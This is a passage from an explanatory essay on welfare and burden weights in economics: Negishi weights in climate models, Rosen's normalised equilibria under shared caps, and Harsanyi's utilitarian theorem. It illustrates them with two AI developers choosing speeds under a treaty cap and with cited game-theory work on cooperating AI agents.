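Stanton's main criticism is that such weights freeze the existing distribution of income. A model that added up utilities without weights would move income from rich regions to poor ones, where each dollar does more good, until incomes were equal. Negishi weights cancel this tendency exactly. Stanton also finds the models inconsistent, because they assume that an extra dollar means more to a poorer generation but not to a poorer region. Few people who use the results know that the weights exist. Policymakers hear that a policy is "optimal", but it is optimal only if one accepts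 that income cannot move between regions.

Nordhaus and Yang wrote that they chose the weights "not as a brief for the existing international distribution of resources and income" but as a starting point for measuring improvements on the world as it is. Keller and colleagues, quoted by Stanton, argued in 2003 that without the weights the far larger problem of underdevelopment would overshadow climate change. Nordhaus later added that if the initial distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is only an algorithm with no moral force. These are reasonable defences of a simulation, but they don't justify presenting its result as what the world should do. Stanton suggests, among other remedies, publishing results both with and without the weights.

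Nordhaus and Yang also found that fixed weights led to enormous capital flows between regions. They limited the flows and recalculated the weights in every period so that the carbon price would be the same everywhere. *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* points out that weights that vary over time alter each country's preferences between present and future. Lang (2025) reports in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* that later work found the resulting solution to be inefficient.

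Lang reran RICE to see how much the choice of weights matters. Counting everyone's utility equally, while still allowing no transfers between regions, raised the optimal uniform carbon price in 2025 by about 15 percent. When prices could also differ between regions, total emissions were 21 percent lower than in the Negishi solution. Africa is the main reason for the higher uniform price. It has the highest marginal damages and the fastest population growth, and its preferred carbon price is more than twice that of the United States, but Negishi weights give it little influence. The uniform price could instead have fallen, since equal weighting raises it only if poorer nations want a higher price than richer ones.

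Nordhaus and Yang adjusted the weights partly because large transfers were unrealistic. Lang keeps the weights separate from political limits by leaving them unchanged and adding a constraint that rules out transfers. The same choice would arise with AI. If Developer 1 would never pay Developer 2 to slow down, a planner can treat that as a constraint without also deciding that Developer 2's losses matter less.

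Legal rights can imply weights too. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) shows that a "right to pollute" and a "right to no pollution" lead to different efficient outcomes, and so to different welfare weights. Those who benefit from lower emissions pay for them if there is a right to pollute, and polluters pay if there is a right to no pollution. Negishi weights implicitly assume a mixture of the two rights. A planner who used them for AI developers would likewise be taking a position on whether developers have a right to go fast or others have a right to be safe from the results.

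### Why a group seldom behaves like one person

Even when a market maximises a weighted sum of utilities, its total demand usually differs from that of a single large consumer. Suppose Developer 1 spends 80 cents of each extra dollar on chips and Developer 2 spends 40. Moving a billion dollars from Developer 2 to Developer 1 raises total spending on chips by $400 million, whereas a single buyer with the same combined budget and facing the same prices would have no reason to change its spending. William Gorman showed in 1953 that the distribution of income has no effect on total demand only if all buyers divide an extra dollar between goods in the same way, however rich they are.

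Negishi's theorem still holds in this example, but the weights have changed. They depend on incomes, which depend on prices. If chips become more expensive, whoever owns chips becomes richer and gets a larger weight. The market still maximises a weighted sum of utilities at each set of prices, but the weights differ from one set of prices to another.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that even if every consumer is perfectly rational, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, provided there are at least as many consumers as goods. Only a few restrictions remain, such as that multiplying all prices and incomes by the same number does not change total demand.

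A worse problem, which Alan Kirman drew attention to in 1992, is that even when a group chooses as a single person would, that imaginary person may prefer one policy to another while every member of the group prefers the opposite. So even if the AI industry's total investment fit the choices of one rational investor, it would be a mistake to treat that investor's utility as a measure of how well the companies were doing.

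### Testing for efficiency when weights shift

A group can be efficient without behaving like one person. In 1998, the economists Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori published a way to test for this in households. They assumed only that a couple's decisions are efficient, so that they maximise a weighted sum of the partners' utilities. The weights could change with prices, income, or who earned the money.

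If the price of tea rises slightly and a person who lives alone gets just enough money to make up for it, their purchases of coffee change by some amount. Economic theory predicts that an equal rise in the price of coffee, compensated in the same way, would change their purchases of tea by exactly the same amount. A couple can break this symmetry, because a price change may also shift weight from one partner to the other. But with two people there is only one relative weight, so every departure from symmetry must result from changes in that weight. The matrix of the couple's compensated responses to prices must therefore be the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of a single row.

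Browning and Chiappori applied this to surveys of household spending in Canada. People living alone passed the symmetry test, but couples failed it, and what couples bought also depended on which partner had the income. The couples therefore did not behave as one person, but they passed every test of the weaker condition, as efficient couples with shifting weights would.

A similar test for the two developers would check whether (9 − x1)(5 − x2) stayed at 3 as ρ changed. If they had a pact and Developer 2 gained influence, the speeds might move from (7.5, 3) to (6, 4), where the product is still 3. The test would be much harder to run on real developers. Browning and Chiappori could compare many households facing different prices, but there are few frontier developers and their circumstances seldom repeat.

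### Well-aligned agents, bad outcomes

Actors who want almost the same thing can still end up far from any weighted optimum. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two AI agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two, and humanity wants it to be as high as possible. Each agent's utility is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own quality is the lower one, or 2 if the two are equal. The table shows some of the payoffs, with Agent 1's first.

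| | Agent 2: 7 | Agent 2: 6 | Agent 2: 5 | Agent 2: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 7 | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1: 6 | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1: 5 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1: 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both choose 7, either can raise its payoff from 9 to 10 by dropping to 6. If both choose 6, either can go from 8 to 9 by dropping to 5. The same holds at every step down, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Each then gets 2 instead of the 9 it would get if both chose 7, and the service is as bad as it can be.

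The problem remains if quality can go up to 700 instead of 7. An agent always gains by undercutting the other by 1, so the equilibrium is still 0, even though the bonus of 4 is now tiny compared with the quality that both agents and humanity care about. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the example can also describe two agents that each perfectly serve a different part of humanity, where the two parts disagree slightly.

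Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study this problem more generally. In a delegation game, each of several people, called principals, has an AI agent that acts for them. The paper defines four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its own principal's |
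| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best response to the others |
| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another |
| Collective capability | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the highest total welfare |

The two developers illustrate the last measure. If their utilities count equally, the total is 21 at (9, 5) and 26 at the optimum of (6, 4). Reaching (7, 3), where the total is 25, would close four fifths of the gap.

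Sourbut and colleagues prove that high scores on some of these measures cannot make up for a low score on another. In some games with two players and two actions, both agents are perfectly loyal and rational, yet in the only equilibrium their principals miss out on almost everything they could have gained. The loss can be just as large when the agents' preferences are also almost identical, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example.

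Agents that are perfectly loyal and cooperate perfectly may still fail to maximise their principals' total utility. Sourbut and colleagues show that the outcome will be Pareto-efficient, but it may not have the highest total unless the agents' utilities have the same relative scales as the principals'. Suppose each developer sends an AI negotiator, and the two negotiators choose the speeds that maximise the sum of their own utilities. Developer 1's negotiator has the utility function u1, and Developer 2's has 0.5u2. Both are perfectly loyal, because halving a utility function changes no preference. But together they maximise u1 + 0.5u2, so they choose (7.5, 3) instead of (6, 4), which maximises u1 + u2. Developer 2 gets −12 instead of −6, and it could not have found the problem by testing its negotiator alone.

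In experiments with randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues varied one of four measures at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. In small games of about ten outcomes, alignment made more difference than capability. The researchers also tried to estimate the measures from a limited sample of outcomes and payoffs, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Judging how well agents cooperate requires knowing what they could have achieved together and what each would have done alone, and a record of their joint behaviour may not show either.

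## Shared limits and the weights that divide their burden

Suppose an enforced treaty caps the two developers' total speed at 10. The cap sets the overall pace of AI development, but not how much each developer has to slow down. Speeds of (6, 4), (7, 3) and (8, 2) all comply. Choosing between them requires a second set of weights, which comes from work economists and mathematicians did in the 1950s and 1960s for different reasons.

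### From Debreu to Rosen

In the games that Nash studied in 1950, the other players' choices affect what a player gets but not what the player may do. Debreu dropped this restriction in *A Social Equilibrium Existence Theorem* (1952), letting the actions of all the other agents determine the subset from which an agent can choose. He gave general conditions under which such a system has an equilibrium, which economists now call a generalised Nash equilibrium.

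In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) used this result to prove that markets can balance. Consumers can buy only what their budgets allow, and those budgets depend on prices and firms' profits, so other agents' choices limit what each consumer can choose. Arrow and Debreu called such a game an "abstract economy". They added a fictitious participant who sets prices to maximise the total value of demand minus supply. This participant gains by raising the price of anything scarce and lowering the price of anything in surplus, as the law of supply and demand requires.

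Each consumer in that model has a separate budget. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, studied games in which both the players' payoffs and their constraints can depend on everyone's strategy. The case now named after him has a single limit that all players share, like the cap on the two developers.

Calderón and Cotrina (2023), in *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*, show that Rosen's existence theorem does not follow directly from the earlier one, because a shared limit can make one player's options shrink abruptly when another player moves slightly. They derive it indirectly, using an ordinary game between two imaginary players who each choose a list of actions, one for each real player. The first only wants to copy the second's list. The second takes the first's list as the status quo and chooses a list within the limit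 that maximises the sum of what each real player would get by switching to its new action alone. When neither imaginary player wants to change its list, the two lists are the same, and no real player can gain by moving alone within the limit.

### Why one cap leaves many equilibria

Without a cap, a little more speed gains Developer 1 9 − x1 per unit and Developer 2 5 − x2 per unit, and each speeds up until its gain is zero. A cap may stop a developer earlier. The gain it still has at that point is its shadow price, since this is what it would get, per unit, if the cap loosened slightly for it alone. Writing the shadow prices as λ1 and λ2, the conditions for an equilibrium are:

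9 − x1 = λ1

5 − x2 = λ2

x1 + x2 = 10

Neither shadow price can be negative, because a developer with a negative one would prefer to slow down, and the cap doesn't prevent that. (In general, a shadow price must also be zero whenever a limit has room to spare. Here there is never room to spare, because at any total below 10 at least one developer wants to go faster and can.)

These are three equations in four unknowns, so they have a line of solutions, running from (5, 5) to (9, 1). At (5, 5), Developer 2 has the speed it would choose without a cap, and Developer 1 bears the whole burden. At (9, 1), the roles are reversed. Between these points, both developers would like to go faster, but neither can unless the other slows down.

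The same count works for larger groups. With N actors who each choose one number and share one binding cap, there are N + 1 equations in 2N unknowns. *On Local Uniqueness of Normalized Nash Equilibria* (Shikhman, 2022) reports that, in general, the equilibria together with their shadow prices typically form a set with N − 1 dimensions for every binding shared limit. For example, five developers under one cap have a four-dimensional set of equilibria.

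The table shows five of the equilibria under the cap. The last column adds the two utilities with equal weights.

| Speeds | Shadow prices | u1 | u2 | u1 + u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 4, 0 | 27.5 | −2.5 | 25 |
| (6, 4) | 3, 1 | 32 | −6 | 26 |
| (7, 3) | 2, 2 | 35.5 | −10.5 | 25 |
| (8, 2) | 1, 3 | 38 | −16 | 22 |
| (9, 1) | 0, 4 | 39.5 | −22.5 | 17 |

Without a cap, developer 1 gets 35.5 and developer 2 gets −14.5. Developer 2, which suffers more from fast development, is worse off at (8, 2) than without a cap, even though total speed has fallen from 14 to 10. Developer 1 is worse off at (6, 4). Only the equilibria from (7, 3) to about (7.7, 2.3) leave neither developer worse off, so the two could agree on the cap and still have good reason to disagree about how to split it.

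### Burden weights

Rosen's way to pick out one equilibrium is to fix the ratio between the shadow prices. Give each actor a positive number, its burden weight, and require that

r1λ1 = r2λ2

This is the missing fourth equation. An equilibrium that satisfies it is a normalised equilibrium. Adding the first two of the earlier equations gives λ1 + λ2 = 14 − 10 = 4, and so:

λ1 = 4r2/(r1 + r2)

x1 = 5 + 4r1/(r1 + r2)

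Developer 2 gets the rest of the cap. Only the ratio of the burden weights matters. Despite the name, a larger burden weight means a lower shadow price and so a lighter burden. With r1 = 3 and r2 = 1, for example, Developer 1 runs 1 below its preferred speed, at 8, while Developer 2 runs 3 below its own, at 2.

If the burden weights are equal, so are the shadow prices, and the result is called a variational equilibrium. In the example it is (7, 3), with a shadow price of 2 for both developers. *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (2018) explains that in economic terms, all the actors put the same marginal value on the shared resource. Some papers use "normalised" only for this case.

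The word "variational" refers to another way to state the condition. At a variational equilibrium, no permitted change to the whole list of actions gives a positive total when each actor's change is multiplied by its own marginal gain and the results are added. At (7, 3), moving to speeds y1 and y2 gives 2(y1 − 7) + 2(y2 − 3) = 2(y1 + y2 − 10), which the cap keeps at or below zero.

*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) describes the variational equilibrium as an equal split of the constraint's burden. The split is equal in shadow prices but not in every measure of burden. At (7, 3), each developer slows down by 2, which is 22 percent of Developer 1's uncapped speed and 40 percent of Developer 2's.

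No positive burden weights produce the two ends of the line. At (5, 5) the shadow prices are 4 and 0, and r1 × 4 cannot equal r2 × 0 unless r1 is zero. Shikhman shows that such gaps can survive small changes to the game, so they don't arise only from convenient numbers. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) solves an almost identical two-player example and interprets the ends as a leader and a follower, where the leader does what it would have done anyway and the follower takes what is left. A first-come, first-served cap could produce something similar.

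### Existence and uniqueness

Rosen proved that a normalised equilibrium exists for every choice of positive burden weights if three conditions hold. Each actor's utility must be concave in its own action, so each additional unit of action adds no more utility than the one before. The set of permitted outcomes must be bounded and convex, and at least one outcome must fall strictly within every limit.

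The proof, which Shikhman restates, resembles the argument with two imaginary players, except that the sum multiplies each real player's utility by that player's burden weight. The imaginary player who writes the new list faces the limit only once, so there is a single shadow price for it, Λ. Dividing Λ by an actor's burden weight gives that actor's own shadow price, which is Λ/r1 for Developer 1 and Λ/r2 for Developer 2. These shadow prices satisfy Rosen's equation.

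Rosen needed a stronger condition for uniqueness. It compares any two different permitted outcomes by multiplying the difference in each actor's action by the difference in its marginal gain and by its burden weight, then adding the results. If the total is always negative, there is exactly one normalised equilibrium for those burden weights. Roughly, an actor's own speed must affect its marginal gain more than the other actors' speeds do. For the two developers, the total is minus r1 times the squared difference in x1, minus r2 times the squared difference in x2, which is negative for any positive burden weights.

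The condition can hold for some burden weights and fail for others. In an earlier variant of the example, a faster rival made speed more valuable, which added 0.2x1x2 to u1 and 0.4x1x2 to u2. In that variant, the condition holds only when r1/r2 is between about 0.04 and 96. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary for a unique equilibrium, and under the cap of 10 the variant still has only one equilibrium at more extreme ratios.

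Without diminishing returns, the variational equilibrium may not be unique. Shikhman gives an example in which two players share one unit of a resource and each gains the same amount from every bit of it. A whole range of splits then has equal shadow prices, so requiring equal burden weights doesn't narrow them down. If returns diminish even slightly, and twice as fast for the second player as for the first, the only variational equilibrium gives the first player two thirds of the resource. So when returns are nearly constant, the selected split can depend on details of the utility functions that are too small to measure.

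When several variational equilibria remain, someone still has to choose one. *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-Theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2025) proposes that the players make this choice by playing a second game, without a trusted centre.

### What the capped system maximises

The developers' potential function, P = 9x1 − x1²/2 + 5x2 − x2²/2, peaks at (9, 5) without a cap and at (7, 3) among the speeds the cap allows. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states more generally that maximising a game's potential under shared convex constraints gives a variational equilibrium. In this sense, the capped developers can still act as if they had one objective.

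But they can also act as if they had a different one. Multiplying the first two terms of P by r1 and the last two by r2 gives a function that, without a cap, peaks at (9, 5) whatever the burden weights are, because each developer's terms contain only its own speed. Under the cap, the peak moves along the line of equilibria as the burden weights change. The weights therefore matter only under the cap, and the developers' incentives alone don't determine them. If the developers settled at (8, 2), an observer could say that they were maximising the version with burden weights of 3 and 1, but they might have settled there only because Developer 1 moved first.

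### Burden weights are not welfare weights

A planner who gives both developers equal welfare weights would choose speeds of (6, 4), which happen to add up to exactly the cap of 10. The cap therefore sets the right total for this planner, but equal burden weights split it wrongly, as (7, 3). Getting (6, 4) requires burden weights of 1 for Developer 1 and 3 for Developer 2, with shadow prices of 3 and 1 respectively.

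A planner with equal welfare weights slows each developer until its own gain from another unit of speed equals the harm that unit does to the other developer. These shadow prices therefore equal the harm each developer does to the other per unit of speed. Equal concern for the two developers thus requires unequal burden weights, with the smaller weight on the developer that does more harm.

Burden weights multiply only what an actor gains from its own action. Rosen's imaginary player adds up what each actor would gain by switching alone, without counting how that switch affects the others. Welfare weights instead multiply an actor's whole utility, including the harm it suffers from others' actions.

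A planner limited to the cap can reach (7, 3) by maximising u1 + 0.6u2, so equal burden weights here have the same effect as counting Developer 2's utility at 60 percent of Developer 1's. At (8, 2), r2/r1 and ρ are both one third. The weighted harms are then equal, since a third of 3 is 1, and they cancel out.

Some burden weights match no welfare weights. At the equilibria between (8, 2) and (9, 1), both developers would gain by slowing down further, below the cap. Going from (9, 1) to (8.6, 0.8), for example, raises Developer 1's utility from 39.5 to about 39.6 and Developer 2's from −22.5 to about −22.1. A very lopsided split can therefore harm even the developer it favours. Both developers would also gain by slowing down further at the equilibria between (5, 5) and (6, 4), so only the equilibria from (6, 4) to (8, 2) are efficient.

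The variational equilibrium also gives a developer less of the permitted speed the more it worries about the overall pace of AI. When the cap binds, total speed is 10 whatever the split, so the developers' losses from total speed are fixed at 10 and 30. The split changes only how much each gains from its own speed before those losses. At (7, 3), another unit would bring Developer 1 a gain of 10 − 7 = 3 and Developer 2 a gain of 8 − 3 = 5. Their shadow prices are nevertheless equal, at 3 − 1 = 2 and 5 − 3 = 2, because each developer subtracts its own dislike of total speed as though its choice still affected the total. Developer 2 subtracts more, so it gets a smaller share of a total that the cap has already fixed.

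### Equal prices depend on units

Many engineers treat the variational equilibrium as the fair choice because it charges everyone the same shadow price. Hall and colleagues argue that this claim depends on comparing utilities between actors, though its users seldom notice. They prove that rescaling any actor's utility leaves the full set of equilibria unchanged, so the set requires no such comparison. But the variational equilibrium generally moves when one actor's utility changes scale and another's doesn't, so choosing it assumes that units of utility are comparable between actors, an assumption called unit comparability.

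Restating Developer 1's utility in units a third as large triples all its numbers, including its shadow price at every split. The line from (5, 5) to (9, 1) doesn't move, because Developer 1's shadow price scales with its utility. But the two developers' shadow prices are now equal at (8, 2), where they are 3 × 1 and 3, instead of at (7, 3). Developer 1 gains a unit of speed and Developer 2 loses one, although neither has changed its preferences. Tripling an actor's utility function has the same effect as tripling its burden weight.

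Hall and colleagues show this with two identical electric cars that share one unit of charge. The equilibria range from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182), and the variational equilibrium is an even split of (0.5, 0.5). When they triple the first car's costs, the set of equilibria doesn't change, but the variational equilibrium moves to about (0.659, 0.341). The tripled costs don't necessarily mean that the first car needs charge more urgently. If drivers care about range and their cars use different amounts of energy per kilometre, the different cost scales might give more charge to the less efficient cars, which Hall and colleagues doubt anyone would want.

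A planner who wants to defend equal prices as fair therefore needs cost functions that describe the actors' real losses, enough information to put those losses on one scale, and a way to collect that information that the actors cannot manipulate. For AI developers, all three would be hard to get. Measuring losses in dollars would supply a common unit, but then equal prices would mean that the last unit of speed was worth the same number of dollars to each developer, which favours whoever has more money to spend. Critics make the same objection to Negishi weights.

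### Choosing by a stated standard

Hall and colleagues would have the planner state a measure of fairness first and then find the equilibrium that does best on it, rather than accept whichever equilibrium equal prices select. They call the result a fair generalised Nash equilibrium. This approach makes the value judgement explicit, and the planner can choose a measure that needs no more comparability than the available information supports.

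For the two developers, different measures favour different equilibria. The sum of utilities is highest at (6, 4), and this measure requires unit comparability. Maximising the utility of the worse-off developer favours (5, 5), because Developer 2 is worse off at every equilibrium and does best there. This measure requires full comparability. The Nash bargaining solution requires no comparability, but it does require a benchmark from which to measure each actor's gain.

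Hall and colleagues applied all three measures to the two cars. With identical costs, all three gave an even split. After the tripling, the Nash bargaining solution did not change, but the highest-sum equilibrium did. The worst-off measure gave the first car the most charge of the three, since that car was now worse off on paper.

Hall and colleagues prove that the variational equilibrium and the highest-sum equilibrium coincide if each actor's costs depend only on its own action. The two usually differ when one actor's action raises the costs of others. In the charging game, every car pays a congestion price that rises with total demand, so each car's charging raises the price for the others. When Hall and colleagues varied the supply in a game with two unequal cars, the two selected equilibria differed by a constant amount over most of the range where the supply fell short. Above about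 1.54 units, there was enough for both cars and only one equilibrium remained, so every measure selected it.

This approach is difficult to compute. With a single shared limit and N actors, a planner can search over N − 1 ratios of burden weights, which for two actors is a search along a line. Even this search can miss the best equilibrium, because there may be no positive burden weights that produce it. For example, (5, 5) is the best equilibrium by the worst-off measure, but no positive burden weights produce it.

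With several shared limits, no general formula for the set of equilibria exists, and even approximating it is hard. Hall and colleagues offer a method for games with quadratic costs and linear limits. It calculates each actor's best response in advance for every combination of limits that might bind, then checks which responses are consistent with one another. With five limits, each actor can have up to 32 combinations, so four actors can have about a million joint combinations. When the planner seeks the highest sum, it can often prepare a formula beforehand. The other two measures may require a new optimisation every time conditions change, and the one for Nash bargaining can have local peaks that are not the best solution overall. Hall and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to larger games and other kinds of cost.

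AI governance might avoid the worst of this, since there are few frontier developers and a treaty might have only one or two main limits. Estimating the developers' utilities would probably be a much bigger obstacle than searching through the equilibria.

### The case for equal prices

Practical advantages help explain the variational equilibrium's popularity. Paccagnan and colleagues show that it exists under broad conditions and is unique under a version of Rosen's condition. They also provide algorithms that find it without any actor revealing its costs. A coordinator announces a price for using the shared resource, each actor responds in its own interest, and the coordinator raises the price if total use exceeds the limit.

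In a simple version of this process, the two developers choose speeds of 9 − λ and 5 − λ when the price per unit of speed is λ. The coordinator starts the price at zero and, at each step, raises it by a quarter of the excess over the cap.

| Price | Speeds | Total speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 5) | 14 |
| 1 | (8, 4) | 12 |
| 1.5 | (7.5, 3.5) | 11 |
| 1.75 | (7.25, 3.25) | 10.5 |

The price approaches 2 and the speeds approach (7, 3). The coordinator needs to see only the total. This arrangement would be attractive for AI, where developers guard information about their costs and plans, as long as they responded honestly to the announced prices.

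However, most of these advantages don't depend on the burden weights being equal. Paccagnan and colleagues note that their results extend easily to other burden weights. To reach (6, 4), the coordinator would charge Developer 1 three times as much per unit as Developer 2, and the same procedure would work. The coordinator would have to know how much each developer was using, but a regulator of a few large developers would need to know that anyway. Uniqueness and speed are therefore reasons to settle on some set of burden weights before the search begins, but not reasons to make them equal.

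Other arguments do favour equal shadow prices. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) compares them to an auction with one price for everybody, and unequal ones to price discrimination. If a planner cannot tell the actors apart, it has no basis for assigning them different shadow prices. This argument is strong when the actors are a million anonymous cars, but weak when they are a handful of companies known to every regulator.

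Unequal prices can also be a sign of a missing market. *Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis* (2018) studies households that trade power with one another, and attributes gaps between their shadow prices to their inability to buy power where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. Tradeable permits are the usual way to create a single price for a capped activity.

Equal prices can also be efficient. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (2019) identifies cases in which the variational equilibrium achieves the highest total utility. In one, each actor's marginal gain from its own action is the same fixed multiple of the group's marginal gain from that action. The two developers don't meet this condition, since another unit of Developer 1's speed is worth 9 − x1 to Developer 1 and 6 − x1 to the pair. Their loss is small, with a total of 25 at (7, 3) against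 a possible 26, but it would grow if their harms to each other became more unequal.

Equal shadow prices sometimes produce behaviour that makes little sense. Pustilnik and Borrelli describe a race between two cars in the same lane, where the car behind may not pass the one in front. The front car wants to hold the other back, and could do so by staying at 0.75. At the variational equilibrium it instead drives forward to 1.125, which takes effort and lets its opponent advance just as far. This happens only because equal shadow prices require both cars to bear the limit equally. Every position from 0.75 to 1.125 is an equilibrium, and the front car would prefer 0.75.

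In *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025), the same researchers deliberately make the burden unequal. They simulate a human and a robot carrying a three-metre load together, with a shared requirement to stay the right distance apart. When the human's shadow price is 5 percent of the total, which corresponds to burden weights of 19 to 1, the human walks straight to the destination and the robot takes a longer route. With equal shadow prices, their efforts are more alike. It makes sense for the robot to do more of the adjusting because it can move faster and accelerate harder. A regulator could similarly use burden weights to put more of a cap's burden on a developer that can slow down easily or one whose speed does more harm to others.

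## Harsanyi's argument that a group should maximise a weighted sum

Suppose the two developers agree to pursue one joint objective. They could maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, the utility of whichever developer is worse off, the product of the two utilities, or a sum with a bonus for equality. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational group must maximise a weighted sum. His premises are about how the actors and the group rank lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome.

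### The premises

The first premise is that each actor's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists four:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The actor can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
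| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same in both cases |

An actor who satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

The second premise is that the group's preferences between lotteries also satisfy these axioms. The third is that the group respects unanimity. If every actor is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if at least one actor prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the actors' expected utilities, with positive weights. For the two developers, this means ranking lotteries by u1 + ρu2 for some positive ρ.

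### Why a sum follows

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with two people who receive fruit. The same steps work for two developers who may each receive a concession, such as a tax break, that doesn't affect the other. Compare two ways of using a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss A | Both get their concessions | Neither does |
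| Toss B | Only Developer 1 does | Only Developer 2 does |

Each toss gives each developer a 50% chance of getting its concession, so both developers are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be indifferent too. Because the group maximises expected value, the two outcomes of Toss A must add up to the same value for the group as the two outcomes of Toss B. If granting neither concession has a value of 0, then granting both is worth as much as granting the first alone plus granting the second alone. The group therefore can't add a bonus for treating the developers equally.

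Now suppose Developer 1 is indifferent between a small concession for certain and a 40 percent chance of a large one. If its utility without a concession is 0, the small one gives it 40 percent as much utility as the large one. Neither concession affects Developer 2, so the group must be indifferent too, and the small concession also adds 40 percent as much to the group's utility as the large one. A concession to Developer 1 therefore adds a fixed multiple of u1 to the group's utility, and that multiple is Developer 1's weight.

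*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about how an AI acting for all of humanity should combine people's preferences, stresses that a group can choose an option that all its members think is worse than another if it satisfies the axioms but uses a rule other than a weighted sum. In the earlier example, a government could license Developer 1, which gives the two developers utilities of (10, 0), license Developer 2, which gives (0, 10), or require a joint project, which gives (4, 4). Suppose the government scores each outcome by the utility of the worse-off developer and maximises the expected score. A coin toss for the licence scores 0 whichever way it lands, so the government requires the joint project, which scores 4. But both developers would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 5.

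### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not determine the weights. They depend on how much the group values a concession to Developer 1 compared with one to Developer 2, and the premises allow any positive weights. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that if the unanimity premise covers only indifference, the weights can be negative. For example, a group that always wanted the opposite of what its members wanted would satisfy that version of the premise.

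Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that different observers would arrive at different weights. He later proposed choosing the units of utility so that all the weights were equal, but, as Mongin and Pivato object, nothing in the theorem justifies this. Changing the units can make any weights equal without changing the group's choices.

A separate argument, which Harsanyi first sketched in 1953, does produce equal weights. An impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of the group, with that member's tastes, would choose to maximise average utility. Equal weights still mean nothing until someone fixes the units of utility, and an observer who thought some positions more likely than others would use unequal weights. Mongin and Pivato also doubt that anybody could fully adopt the preferences of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, and a company's preferences would be even harder to adopt.

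### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967 with an example that *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) discusses at length. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. The licensing decision has the same structure. If the government is indifferent between licensing Developer 1 and licensing Developer 2, independence requires it to also be indifferent between licensing Developer 1 and tossing a coin to choose between them. Many people would prefer the toss, because it gives both developers a fair chance.

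Harsanyi rejected Diamond's objection. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called the postulates behind expected utility "absolutely compelling" for serious policy decisions. In a 1975 reply to Diamond, quoted by Epstein and Segal, he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". He argued that chance has already decided who was born with which talents, so another lottery adds nothing. Critics of Diamond's view also argue that a government that prefers fair lotteries could never finish deciding. If the coin lands in favour of Developer 1, the government again has to choose between licensing Developer 1 and tossing a coin, and fairness again seems to favour the toss.

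Epstein and Segal answer that this assumes the government ignores the first toss. Developer 2 has had its chance and no longer has an equal claim, so there is no reason to toss again. They replace independence for the group with two conditions that apply when the group is indifferent between A and B. The first, which is weaker than independence, requires the group to be indifferent between a one-third chance of A (and otherwise B) and a two-thirds chance of A (and otherwise B). The second contradicts independence. It requires the group to prefer an even chance of A or B to either one for certain if some members prefer A and others prefer B. With the unanimity premise and continuity, these conditions imply that group welfare is a quadratic function of the members' utilities, which can include their squares and products. This answers Harsanyi, but it makes the group's ranking depend on chances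 that members once had and no longer have.

Some reasons for lotteries are compatible with Harsanyi's axioms. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial held that the victims should have been selected by lot. One of the judge's reasons was that a lot guards against "partiality and oppression". A weighted sum can take this reason into account, since favouritism has consequences of its own.

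Bargaining poses a harder problem for Harsanyi's argument. In the comments on the post about humanity's AI, one reader imagines two agents with incompatible plans for the universe. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of getting its way. Neither would accept a plan that is certain to give the other everything, but both would accept a coin toss, which raises each agent's chance to 50 percent. An arrangement acceptable to both must therefore rank the toss above either sure outcome, which violates independence. They could toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves only the winner. That AI would satisfy the axioms, but the preference for tossing the coin would still violate independence.

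### What the sum adds up

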